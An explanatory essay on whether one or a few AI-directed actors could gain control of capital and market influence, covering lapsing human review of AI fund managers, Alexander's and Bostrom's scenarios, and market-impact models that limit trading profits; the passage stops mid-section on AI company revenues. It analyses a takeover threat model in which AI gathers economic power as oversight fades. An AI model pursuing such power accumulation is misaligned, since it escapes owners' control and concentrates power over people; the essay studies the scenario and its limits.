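# AI-controlled capital: how a few AI-directed actors could gain economic power and influence markets

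## What it means for an AI to control capital

AI-controlled capital is money, company shares, buildings, machines and other assets whose use an AI system decides in practice. Software has traded shares and screened loan applications for decades. The newer worry is that one AI system, or a handful, might come to direct so much of the world's capital that everyone else would have to plan around their decisions.

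In its strongest form, the claim is that whoever directs enough of the money invested in or lent to companies decides which companies get it. Companies need that money to start, grow and survive a bad year. Large purchases raise a share's price and large sales lower it, so the same actor also influences what companies are worth and therefore how cheaply they can raise more money. If it also makes banks' lending decisions, it influences who can buy a house or keep a shop open. All of this could happen through ordinary, legal transactions, though much of the influence would never appear as a transaction, because a company with one main source of funding tends to do what that funder wants without being asked.

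An AI-directed actor is a company, fund, account or group of these in which an AI system makes the economic decisions in practice, whoever the legal owner is. An AI could control capital this way even if it could not legally own anything, because ownership and control are often separate. Ownership is the legal right to an asset and its income, while control is the practical ability to decide how to use it. For example, a landlord who lives abroad may own a flat and collect the rent while a letting agent picks the tenants, sets the rent and hires the plumber. The agent controls the flat in practice, although the landlord can dismiss the agent at any time.

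### Three arrangements that people confuse

A person who owns a company that sells AI can gain economic power without an AI deciding where any money goes. Radio Generation's *Elon Musk reclaims trillionaire status as Tesla, SpaceX shares surge* (2026), for example, lists AI ventures among the businesses of Musk, the richest person in the world. If AI makes him richer, the power he gains belongs to a human. That may be worrying, but people have long had the same worry about the very rich.

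An AI can also manage money for human owners under delegated discretion, meaning that the owners let a manager, human or AI, make decisions without asking them each time. People with workplace pensions have given someone this authority. Norway's oil fund is a large example run by humans. The Norwegian state owns the money, and Norges Bank Investment Management, part of the country's central bank, chooses the investments within rules set by the state. The state sees the results and can change the rules or the manager.

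Another case is an AI whose decisions no human effectively reviews. It can have the same contract and owner as the AI manager, and the owner can have the same right to withdraw the money, but no one is in a position to use that right. This could easily happen with shareholder voting. Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) reported that in the first half of the year it voted on 76,000 proposals at 7,000 shareholder meetings. One reviewer who gave each proposal five minutes would need about 6,300 hours, which is more than three years of full-time work. A team can keep up with that, but if an AI did the voting and the team were cut to one person, that person would have to approve most votes without reviewing them.

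No clear line separates an AI manager whose decisions the owner reviews from one whose decisions nobody reviews, and an owner could move from the first to the second without noticing. Checking costs money, and if the AI has been right for five years, the checks look like waste. A competitor who has dropped them also has lower costs. The right to withdraw still gives owners some control, but only if they learn of something to object to and can get their money out at a decent price.

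Evidence about human-owned AI companies, such as their enormous valuations, doesn't show that AI controls capital without human review, though much loose talk about AI taking over the economy uses it that way. A chip maker can be worth trillions of dollars while people make every investment decision in the world.

### Shares, order books and deposits

A share is part ownership of a company. It entitles its holder to part of any profit the company pays out, and usually to a vote on who sits on the board. If ten friends each put up a tenth of the money for a café, any six of them can outvote the rest. In a big listed company, most holders are small and many never vote, so a block of well under half the shares can decide the outcome.

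Market capitalisation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026) put the fund's 1.28% stake in the chip maker Nvidia at $62 billion, which implies about $4.8 trillion for the whole company. That figure doesn't mean anyone could buy or sell all of Nvidia for that amount, because the order book contains orders for only a limited number of shares at each price.

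An order book is the list of prices at which people are currently willing to buy or sell. Suppose that sellers of some share offer 100 at $10.00, another 200 at $10.05 and another 500 at $10.20. A buyer who wants 100 pays $10.00 each, but a buyer who wants 500 has to buy from all three offers, paying $10.10 on average and raising the last price to $10.20. That 2% rise is the buyer's price impact, which is how much someone's own buying or selling changes an asset's price. Liquidity is how much of an asset one can trade quickly without moving its price much. A house is much less liquid than a ten-dollar note, because selling a house within two weeks usually means accepting a lower price.

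Even the largest fortunes are hard to turn into cash quickly. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, calculated that Musk could give everyone on the planet $90 and still have $298 billion. To do that, he would first have to turn more than $700 billion of wealth into cash, and most of his wealth is in SpaceX shares. Radio Generation cites a Bloomberg estimate that he holds 4.76 billion of them, worth roughly $795 billion at about $167 each. Nobody could sell shares on that scale quickly at close to that price.

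Market makers are firms that keep everyday trading smooth by continuously offering both to buy and to sell an asset. They earn the difference between the two prices, as an airport currency booth does. They have no duty to absorb a trillion dollars' worth of an asset.

Unlike share trading, bank lending creates money. When a bank lends a baker $100,000 for new ovens, it credits the baker's account with a new $100,000 deposit rather than moving money out of a saver's account. Whoever approves loans therefore decides who gets newly created money. A capital requirement limits this lending by setting the minimum share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that its owners' money must fund.

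### How much capital there is

The four wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) add up to about $517.7 trillion in household wealth at the end of 2025. UBS estimates that the 56 markets covered hold over 92% of the world's wealth, so the global total is higher, though below $563 trillion. The UBS figure includes homes, which funds can't buy in bulk on a stock exchange. InvestmentNews' *Hong Kong dethrones Switzerland as the world's top wealth hub* (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate of $333 trillion for financial wealth alone in 2025.

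Listed companies had a combined market capitalisation of $151.94 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the World Federation of Exchanges' *New WFE Data* (2026). The latest total for bank assets is $191 trillion at the end of 2024, reported in PYMNTS's *Non-Bank Financial Groups’ Assets Exceed Banks by $65 Trillion* from figures by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The Financial Stability Board (2025) put the assets of pension funds, insurers, investment funds and other nonbanks at $256.8 trillion, or 51% of all financial assets, so an actor that controlled every bank would still have less than half. World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects $126.3 trillion for 2026.

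| | Total | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household wealth, end of 2025 (56 markets) | $517.7tn | $5.2tn | $51.8tn | $258.8tn |
| Financial wealth, 2025 | $333tn | $3.3tn | $33.3tn | $166.5tn |
| Listed shares, end of 2025 | $151.9tn | $1.5tn | $15.2tn | $76.0tn |
| Bank assets, end of 2024 | $191tn | $1.9tn | $19.1tn | $95.5tn |
| World output, 2025 | $118.2tn | $1.2tn | $11.8tn | $59.1tn |

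Adding these rows together would count some assets more than once, since a saver's Nvidia shares appear in the first three. It would also mix output, which is measured over a year, with amounts measured at a single point in time.

Norway's fund is the natural comparison because it is the world's largest single investor, according to Business Today, and it owns a little over 1% of the world's listed shares. Firms that manage other people's money direct more, but they own little of it. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Milliyet's *Norveç Varlık Fonu üçüncü çeyrekte zarar açıkladı* (2026) puts that at $2.352 trillion and reports that the fund has stakes in more than 7,100 companies and holds on average 1.5% of the world's listed shares. A rougher calculation gives a lower share. Norges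 Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026) reports that the fund had 72.1% of its money in shares at mid-year, and 72.1% of $2.352 trillion is about $1.7 trillion, or 1.1% of the year-end value of all listed shares. The two percentages probably differ because of what each count includes.

Because the fund's manager is part of Norway's central bank, the fund is also the largest shareholding managed by a central bank, although the money belongs to the state. The Bank of Japan is better known for buying shares, having built a large stake in the Tokyo market through exchange-traded funds to support the economy, but its holding is smaller than the Norwegian fund's.

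Forbes estimated Musk's fortune at about $1 trillion in early October 2026, according to Radio Generation. Bloomberg had put it at $902 billion a few days earlier. A trillion dollars is 0.2% of the world's household wealth and would buy less than 1% of the world's listed shares. Musk's fortune is also volatile, having risen by $61 billion in a single day.

No single owner has ever come close to holding a tenth of all listed shares or half of the world's household wealth. A tenth of listed shares is worth about as much as the combined wealth of the 2,919 billionaires UBS counted in 2025, which Weekly Echo's *Global Billionaire Wealth Reaches All-Time High In 2025* (2025) gives as $15.8 trillion. Half of household wealth is slightly more than the $250.6 trillion held by the world's 58 million people worth at least $1 million, by UBS's figures.

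These percentages are a poor guide to influence, though. Norway's fund spreads its money so widely that it has a little influence over a great many companies and controls almost none of them. Its return in the first half of 2026 was within 0.22 percentage points of its benchmark index, so it was mostly earning what the market earned. An actor with the same $2.35 trillion could instead concentrate it. At quoted prices, that would buy just under half of Nvidia or all of a great many smaller companies, although those prices would not hold, for the reasons above. Ownership is an even poorer guide to influence when investors delegate decisions, because an AI manager can direct trillions of dollars that it doesn't own.

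### Where the idea came from

The picture of automated investors owning automated firms owes much to *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The essay starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company's inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to feed, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a customer drives her child to soccer practice. To raise profits, the company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business-running program. An algorithm-run venture capital fund becomes the owner, and the customers become trucks that carry raw materials for other automated firms. Algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that supply other such companies. The growth statistics look excellent, but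 hardly anything in the system still serves a human purpose.

The argument's main strength is that each replacement pays for itself, so the result can come about without anyone wanting it. Alexander also argues that machine investors might outperform human ones even without being much cleverer, because human hedge fund managers take large fees and a fund that doesn't pay them starts with an advantage.

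He raises the main objection himself. Humans must have financed the first company, so the chain of shareholders ought to end in humans, however many companies own one another, though he isn't sure of this. An artificial agent with its own goals would then have only as much power as its share of the money. He sees two ways this could fail. Firms might accidentally form a closed loop, such as a steel company and a mining-robot company that trade only with each other. Or each of a hundred layers of companies might depart slightly from what the layer beneath it wants, until the top one is far from anything a person asked for. Graeme, a commenter on the essay, argued that the economy can automate only as fast as humans put AIs in charge, which leaves time to do something else.

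The shareholder of last resort offers less reassurance than it seems to, because owning capital is different from controlling it. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns a fund that owns a company that owns a mine is entitled to some of the income but already has no practical say over the mine, even with humans at every layer. The people in those layers provide the protection because they can notice a bad decision and reverse it, but in the essay's scenario those people are gone.

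In Alexander's economy, however, a great many algorithms compete with no single one in control, and the essay gives no reason why capital should concentrate in one or a few of them. He also thought the scenario unlikely, writing, "I don't think the future will be like this." He expected a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

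In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines how one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. He names six sets of skills that would help, including hacking, social manipulation, technology research and economic productivity. An AI that does valuable work can generate wealth and use it to buy influence, services and more computer hardware. Bostrom also considers a world of many competing AIs, in which humans who own capital could become very rich as long as their property rights survived.

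Together, the two accounts suggest how capable the AI in the claim would have to be. A system as powerful as Bostrom's might not use the stock market for long, because it would have quicker ways to reach its goals. A system only slightly better than a good fund manager would be one competitor among many. The claim is most plausible between these two levels, where AI allocates capital much better than people do but still has to work through prices, contracts and banks. One of the main disagreements between believers and sceptics is how wide that range is and how long AI development would stay inside it.

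### The steps that must all hold

One or a few AI systems could shape companies, share prices and credit only if all of the following were true.

1. AI-directed actors obtain capital in bulk. They could win it by trading, earn it and reinvest the profits, or persuade owners to hand it over for management. One of these routes is enough.
2. Their advantage lasts. An excess return, meaning a return above that of the market or the rest of the economy, tends to shrink once competitors have similar AI, and clients can leave a manager who disappoints them.
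3. The capital gathers under one system or a few. A thousand AI-run funds that want different things are just a market.
4. Human review lapses, so that the owners keep their legal rights and lose the practical ability to use them.
5. The money buys the power. Directing capital has to change what companies do, where share prices settle and who gets loans, by more than other investors and lenders can undo.
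6. Governments, courts and rivals fail to stop it, or decide not to.

If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 26% chance. At 50% a step, the chance is under 2%. These estimates are easy to misuse because the steps are far from independent. An AI good enough to keep its advantage for years would probably also be good at reassuring its owners and outbidding its rivals, so the later steps could be much more likely after the early ones have happened than they look in isolation. Even if the chain stops at the third step, it could still cause damage, since a thousand separate funds running similar models might all sell on the same morning.

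## Growing rich by trading

Financial markets are the obvious place for an AI to start building a fortune, because a trader needs no factory, staff or customers. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, argued in a March 2026 social media post that trading would be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition" (quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret*, 2026). He concluded that the first laboratory to build one would almost certainly keep it secret for as long as it could, since trading would earn more than selling access to the model.

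He presumably means that a share price reflects what people expect, so an AI that predicts better than people will know when the price is wrong. Trades also pay off quickly, and most sellers neither know nor care who is buying. One estimate from an internet forum is that an AI with general intelligence, meaning that it can do any mental work a person can, might make 2% a day by anticipating other traders' moves.

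With about 252 trading days in a year, 2% a day compounds very quickly:

| Years of trading | $1 million becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | $147 million |
| 2 | $21.6 billion |
| 3 | $3.2 trillion |
| 4 | $467 trillion |

The account would be worth more than all the world's listed shares, about $152 trillion, after roughly three years and nine months. Nobody can own more shares than exist, so the growth would have to stop before then. How early it stops determines whether trading could give an AI a large part of the world's capital or only a very good start.

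### Why perfect information isn't enough

Price impact stops it first. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built the standard model of how a trader's own orders limit its profit, and his trader is already better informed than any real AI could hope to be. The model has three kinds of traders. An insider knows exactly what a share is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons that have nothing to do with its value, such as needing cash for a house. Competing market makers set the price, but they see only the total of everyone's orders. They can't tell which orders come from the insider, so they treat heavy net buying as a sign that the share may be worth more and raise the price:

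p = p₀ + λ × (x + u)

Here p₀ is the price before trading, x is the number of shares the insider buys, u is the net number the noise traders buy, and λ (lambda) is how much the price rises for each share of net buying. With one round of trading, λ equals half the standard deviation of the share's value divided by the standard deviation of noise trading. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a quantity from its average. Prices therefore react strongly when insiders could know a lot and few other people are trading.

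Suppose the market values a share at $100 with a standard deviation of $10, and noise trading has a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. Each net purchase of 10,000 shares then raises the price by 50 cents. An insider who knows the share is worth $110 makes the most by buying 100,000 shares, which raises the price to $105 on average and leaves a profit of $500,000. Buying 200,000 would raise the price to $110 and leave no profit. *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information*, a set of university notes on the model, shows that half of the private information ends up in the price even when the insider trades the most profitable amount.

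More intelligence wouldn't help this insider, who already knows the right answer. The insider's average profit depends on how uncertain everyone else is and on the amount of noise trading, which Kyle describes as camouflage. If ordinary investors became nervous and halved their trading, the insider's profit would halve too. The insider does better by buying gradually over many rounds, but the total profit is still limited. *How efficiency shapes market impact* (2011) argues more broadly that price impact works against any fund that becomes too large.

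### How much a large order costs

In Kyle's equation, an order twice as large has twice the impact. Measurements of real markets give a different curve. Large investors split a big purchase into many small ones over minutes or days, and researchers call the whole purchase a metaorder. Its average impact follows what they call the square-root law:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Impact is the percentage by which the metaorder moves the price from start to finish. Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the share's normal daily trading volume, and σ (sigma) is its daily volatility, the standard deviation of its daily price changes. Y is a number close to 1 that researchers estimate from data. For a share with a volatility of 2% and Y = 1, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by 0.4%.

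Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) write in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that the law holds across many markets and periods. All three work at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, so they have a commercial reason to get this right. They also point out that trading speed hardly affects impact. An order that makes up 0.1% of trading while it lasts has about the same impact as one of the same total size that makes up 1% and finishes ten times sooner. Even a very patient AI therefore could not avoid the cost by trading more slowly.

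The best test so far is *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which used data on every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. For each liquid share, it estimated the exponent δ, which should be 0.5 if price impact rises with the square root of trade size. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method. The average for the 1,293 most active traders was 0.493, so the square-root law seems to apply to individual traders as well as individual shares.

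Other evidence for the square-root law is weaker, and some conflicts with it. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that a square root fitted much better than a straight line. The study is by one independent researcher and covers one share, and he had to guess which anonymous trades belonged together. *Beyond the square root* (2014) presents evidence that a logarithm describes impact better, which would make very large orders cheaper than the square root implies. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) reports that some orders on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid had an impact well below the square-root prediction.

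Researchers also disagree about why the law holds. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) used the Tokyo data to build artificial metaorders by scrambling which trader had placed which order. These had the same impact as real ones, so the volume itself seems to move the price, whoever is trading. Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) instead proposes that other traders adapt to each participant's stream of orders until it leaves no predictable pattern in the price. Bouchaud and colleagues object that in an anonymous market, traders would have to be implausibly good at working out which orders come from the same participant. If they are right, an AI would gain little by disguising its orders, because their impact doesn't depend on anyone recognising who placed them.

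### The best size for a trade

With the square-root law, one can calculate how much money a good prediction is worth. Suppose that an AI expects a share to rise by g, a percentage of its price. It doesn't pay the full impact on every share it buys, because the early purchases happen before the price has moved much. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) gives the average cost as the peak impact divided by 1 + δ, which is two thirds of the peak for a square root. *A Million Metaorder Analysis of Market Impact on the Bitcoin* (2014) cites earlier studies in which the price also settles at about two thirds of its peak after the buying ends. The AI's expected profit is then:

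profit = Q × (g − ⅔ × Y × σ × √(Q/V))

A small order makes too little use of the prediction, and a very large one spends all the gain on impact. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives the best size, Q*:

Q* = V × (g / (Y × σ))²

At that size the profit is g × Q*/3, so impact eats two thirds of the gain and the AI keeps a third.

If g = 1%, σ = 2% and Y = 1, the most profitable purchase is a quarter of the day's volume, and the profit is 0.083% of that volume. For a share that trades $10 billion a day, the AI would buy $2.5 billion and make $8.3 million. If it bought 2.25 times as much, it would make nothing. The result depends heavily on Y, which averaged 0.84 when Sato and Kanazawa estimated it by share and 1.5 when they estimated it by trader. With Y = 1.5, the most profitable purchase falls to 11% of the day's volume and the profit to 0.037%.

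Researchers have not measured the law well for trades as large as a quarter of daily volume. Bouchaud and colleagues put the usual range at up to about a tenth of daily volume, and *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) likewise limits the law to small shares of volume and to trades that are neither very fast nor very slow. An AI that stopped at a tenth would make 0.058% of daily volume, so the exact formula isn't essential. The calculation also leaves out the cost of selling the shares, so it overstates the AI's profit.

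In the formula, Q* grows with the square of g and profit grows with its cube, so an AI that doubled its expected gain per trade would make eight times as much. This supports the view that an AI could grow rich by trading. But with g = 2%, the AI would have to buy as much as the whole market normally trades in a day, and the square-root rule should not be relied on at that size. If the AI kept its purchases to a tenth of daily volume, doubling g would raise its profit from 0.058% to 0.158% of daily volume, a bit less than three times as much.

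These numbers also imply a limit to growth of 2% a day. Suppose an AI finds a 1% mispricing every day in shares that together trade $100 billion a day, which is already far beyond what any known trader can do. At the most profitable trade size, it would use $25 billion and make $83 million a day, or about $21 billion a year. That daily profit is 2% of a $4.2 billion account but only 0.003% of a $3.2 trillion account. Once the AI has enough money to trade at the most profitable size, extra money adds nothing to its trading profit, so the account grows by a roughly fixed amount each day instead of a fixed percentage.

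### Where trading profits come from

Every investor can earn the market return at the same time, because it comes from company profits. But investors together own the whole market, so one can beat it only if others fall behind by the same total amount, before costs. However capable an AI is, it can't gain more by beating the market than other investors are willing to lose relative to it.

The amount investors spend on trying to beat the market is a rough measure of how much there is to win by trading. In *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008), the economist Kenneth French added up the fees, expenses and trading costs of investing in American shares and subtracted what it would have cost if everyone had simply held the market. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year from 1980 to 2006. Applied to all listed shares at the end of 2025, that percentage comes to about $1 trillion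 a year. This estimate is probably too high for shares today, because fund fees have fallen considerably since 2006 and investors in many countries trade less actively than those in the United States. It also leaves out bonds, currencies, commodities and derivatives, where there is more to win.

The largest trading firms earn a small part of this. According to press reports, Jane Street had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024, and Citadel Securities had about $9.7 billion. These totals can grow quickly, as Jane Street earned around $10 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone. Still, an AI that earned the two firms' combined 2024 revenue every year, with no costs, would need 50 years to buy 1% of the world's listed shares at end-2025 prices. Reinvesting the profits in shares wouldn't shorten this much, because other shareholders would earn the same market return.

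An AI could try to take a much larger part. If it won a tenth of the $1 trillion every year, it would earn more than three times what the two firms together earned in 2024 and could buy 1% of listed shares in about 15 years. If it won all of it, it could buy 10% in the same time. But it would have replaced every active fund manager and trading firm in the world, and those trading against it would have had 15 years to notice that they always lost.

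Traders who notice they are losing to better traders tend to stop trading. A pension fund, for example, can move its money to an index fund, which holds the whole market and trades very little. In Kyle's model this amounts to less noise trading, so the remaining orders move prices more and the AI earns less. Some traders would stay because they want something other than profit from the trade. An airline that fixes its fuel price a year ahead will accept a small expected loss in exchange for knowing its costs.

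### Why good funds stop growing

A successful fund attracts money as well as rivals, and the money alone can remove the fund's excess return. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green explained how in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). In their model, some managers have skill, but each extra dollar is harder to invest well than the one before. Investors keep adding money to a fund that has done well until it is so large that its expected return after fees is no better than the market's. The manager is as skilled as before and earns more in fees.

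To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a fund can beat the market by almost 10% on its first dollars, and this margin falls by one percentage point for every $1 billion under management. If the fund charges a 1% fee, clients will keep adding money until it reaches $9 billion, where the fee takes all of the remaining 1% margin. The manager then earns $90 million a year. If the manager traded only its own money, it would stop at $5 billion, where a 5% margin brings in $250 million a year, because growing further would reduce that profit.

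Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that lets computer models choose its trades, has run its Medallion fund in much this way. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, which may be the best long-term record in investing. At a steady 66%, $1 million would have grown to almost $7 trillion over those 31 years. Medallion's trading profits totaled only a little over $100 billion, because the firm kept the fund at around $10 billion, paid out the gains and eventually let almost nobody but its own staff invest. Its managers evidently thought a larger fund would not have earned more.

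Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors. Forward Future's *The influence of modern artificial intelligence on the stock market* reports that the two main ones returned 22.7% and 15.6% in a single year. Those are good returns, but they are far below Medallion's 66%, even though the same firm runs all three funds. Medallion is the closest thing to a proven automated system for making money, yet after three decades it held less than 0.01% of the current value of the world's listed shares.

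None of this refutes Mollick, who wrote about the fastest way to make money from a superhuman AI. He may be right that trading would bring in the first few billion dollars sooner than anything else. A few billion would pay for a lot of computer hardware, but turning it into trillions would be difficult.

### How well AI trades now

These limits would apply even to a perfect trader, and current AI systems are far from perfect. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, uses a mathematical model to work out when AI traders should beat human ones. Each human in the model receives a private, somewhat unreliable signal of what an asset is worth. The AI traders see only prices and improve by reinforcement learning, trying out different trading rules and keeping those that earn the most. The humans range from naive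 traders, who use their own signal and ignore the information in the price, to fully rational ones, who combine the two and allow for what everyone else is doing.

The most sophisticated humans always beat the AI in this model. Naive humans also beat it when there is a lot of noise trading, because prices then contain too little information for the AI to learn from. When noise trading is low enough, the AI can beat the naive humans, but only if their private signals are moderately accurate. Very accurate signals give the humans too large an advantage, and very poor ones add too little information to prices. AI traders that start with different strategies end up with the same one, which is a form of herding, where many investors make the same trade at the same time. As more AI traders join, each one's profit falls towards zero.

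This is less reassuring for humans if AIs also have private information. Dou and colleagues assumed that only humans do, to isolate what an AI can learn from prices alone. A real AI trader could read every company filing on the day it came out and might well know more than most people. The result about crowding doesn't depend on humans being better informed, though, and it matters more for an AI-directed actor that hopes to stay ahead while others buy similar systems.

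In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) put AI traders in a simulated market modelled on ten American shares. One, two or five traders, with combined wealth of 1%, 5% or 10% of a share's market capitalisation, learned by trial and error how much to invest. The researchers compared their returns with what perfectly rational traders with the same public information would earn. A single AI trader with 1% of the market capitalisation made about 3.7% per period, against 4.6% for a rational one. With 10%, the rational trader's return fell to 2.2%, because its own trades moved the price against it, and the AI made almost nothing. Five AI traders with 10% between them lost nearly 2% per period, whereas five rational traders would have gained 1.2%.

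The AI traders did badly together because they disrupted one another's learning. Each learned by experimenting, and its experimental trades moved the price at random, so the others couldn't tell which of their own decisions had worked. To check this, Gufler and colleagues trained one AI trader alongside rational traders and then tested it against the usual AI opponents. With five traders and 10% of the market capitalisation, it earned about 2.8% more per period than one that had trained alongside other AIs. A real firm would train its system on past data first, which avoids some of the problem. But past prices don't react to the new trader's orders, so testing on past data tends to make a strategy look better than it will be with real money.

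Both studies concern traders that learn from rewards. General-purpose language models work differently and know a great deal about the world before they make their first trade. The investment firm Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a game in which four of them got a remarkable advantage. They read the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before its publication, with any mention of market moves blacked out, and then bet on American shares and government bonds. There were 15 front pages from 2008 to 2022. Each model started with an imaginary $1 million, could borrow to make larger bets and played the game ten times:

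| Model (standard version) | Average final wealth | Bets in the right direction | Average bet on shares, as a multiple of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | $2.59 million | 60.7% | 10.8 |
| ChatGPT | $1.47 million | 54.3% | 6.9 |
| Grok | $0.97 million | 48.8% | 11.9 |
| Gemini | $0.49 million | 42.3% | 11.7 |

Even with tomorrow's news, the best of these models was right only about three times in five. A more powerful version of Claude was right 67.9% of the time and ended with $3.34 million on average. Five very successful human traders had averaged $2.3 million in an earlier round, so the best models were at about the level of experts. All the days were in the past, so the models' training data could have included what happened next, which may have helped them. But laboratories have released stronger models since.

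The bets were far too large. A trader holding shares worth 12 times their wealth loses everything if the market falls by a little over 8%. Large swings also do damage when the average bet wins, because someone who gains 50% and then loses 50% is down by a quarter. The more powerful version of Gemini made 8.3% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 53.3%, and still lost almost half of its money. All four models could explain how to size bets on a biased coin, but they didn't apply this to shares. When Elm Wealth told the more powerful versions to read its book on the subject before playing, Gemini finished with $1.3 million, although its predictions were hardly better. The models' poor bet sizing won't protect human traders for long, because a book can correct it.

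Contests with real money test models on market prices they can't have memorized. In the autumn of 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in its Alpha Arena contest. After little more than two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up by about 22%, while four of the six had lost money and GPT-5 was down by more than 60%. These results mostly reflect how much risk each model took with borrowed money, and they are weak evidence of skill. Even for an excellent fund, whose average yearly excess return is as large as its standard deviation, it takes about four years of results before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

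Ron Minsky, who co-heads the technology group at Jane Street, suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trading might need general intelligence, in an interview summarised in *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*. The idea is plausible, because the price of a chip maker's shares can depend on an election, a factory fault or a rumour about a rival, and also on how other traders interpret each of these. If trading does need general intelligence, nobody will build a superhuman AI trader long before building an AI that can do most other mental work. The first laboratory to build such a system would have many other uses for it, and competitors with similar systems would probably soon be trading against that laboratory.

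### New information and new markets

People who expect AI to grow rich by trading have a good reply to much of this. Today's trading profits reflect what today's traders can find out, and a far better AI could find out things that nobody is trading on yet. For example, it might work out from scattered public data that a drug trial will succeed. It could also run thousands of copies of itself, each studying a different company, whereas a hedge fund can't quickly double its number of brilliant analysts. *Generative AI and the finance industry* distinguishes AI that uncovers hidden information from AI that only fuels an arms race among traders. Uncovering information is useful to everyone, because companies with good prospects can then raise money more cheaply.

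Price impact limits these profits too. Suppose a drug company has 100 million shares at $10 each, and the AI correctly predicts a price of $20 after the trial. If it quietly buys 5% of the company at an average of $13 and sells at $20, it makes $35 million. The AI would need about 43,000 trades this profitable to pay for 1% of the world's listed shares. Thousands of copies of the AI could look for such trades, but each discovery can be used only once, and new ones would become rarer as the AI's own trading made prices more accurate.

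An AI could also profit from new markets. It might offer insurance against risks that no company covers today, or trade assets that are now too small or too complicated to be worth an analyst's time. It would then earn money by providing something people want, so its gains wouldn't have to be other traders' losses. Much of what it might discover about companies could be used in the same way. An AI that could tell which battery design will work might earn more by making the battery than by buying shares in a company that does, because profit from customers doesn't depend on how many shares change hands in a day.

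## Earning, reinvesting and outgrowing the rest of the economy

An AI could grow rich by selling its work. A company run by an AI might write software, design drugs or do other firms' accounts, then spend the profit on more computers so it can do more of this work. It needn't make anyone else poorer. But other people are usually getting richer too, so the company's share of the world's wealth rises only while its wealth grows faster than the rest of the world's.

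### How fast a small share can grow

Call the actor's share of world wealth s. Then s/(1 − s) is its wealth divided by everyone else's, or its odds. If the actor's wealth grows at the rate a and everyone else's at the rate b, the odds after t years are:

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × e^((a − b) × t)

Here s₀ is the share at the start and e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the two growth rates matters. Growth compounds continuously, so a 10-point advantage multiplies the odds by 1.105 a year and a 100-point advantage by 2.72.

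Suppose the actor starts with $1 trillion, roughly Elon Musk's fortune, and the world has the $517.7 trillion of household wealth that UBS counted. To own half of the total, the actor has to increase the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's by a factor of 516.7, which has a natural logarithm of 6.25. With a 10-point advantage in annual growth, that takes 6.25/0.10, or about 62 years. With a 100-point advantage, it takes a little over 6 years.

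| Growth advantage | Years to reach 1% | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 33 | 81 | 125 |
| 10 points | 17 | 41 | 62 |
| 25 points | 7 | 16 | 25 |
| 100 points | 1.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

An actor starting with $1 billion instead of $1 trillion would need only about twice as long, or roughly 13 years with a 100-point advantage. Halving the advantage would also double the time, and advantages are easy to lose. Renaissance's Medallion fund kept a lead far larger than 10 points for three decades, but it did so by limiting its size.

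A large lead in growth rate also becomes harder to keep as the actor gets bigger. The growth rate of the world's wealth is the average of the actor's rate and everyone else's, weighted by how much each owns. If the actor's wealth grows at 103% a year and everyone else's at 3%, the world's wealth grows at 4% when the actor owns 1% of it and at 53% when the actor owns half. To keep its lead at that size, the actor would need the economy to grow faster than it ever has, or it would have to take wealth from others.

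### What AI companies earn now

The revenue of the leading AI companies has grown much faster than any rate in the table. Anthropic took in $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic revenue jumps to US$16.8 billion in quarter before IPO* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

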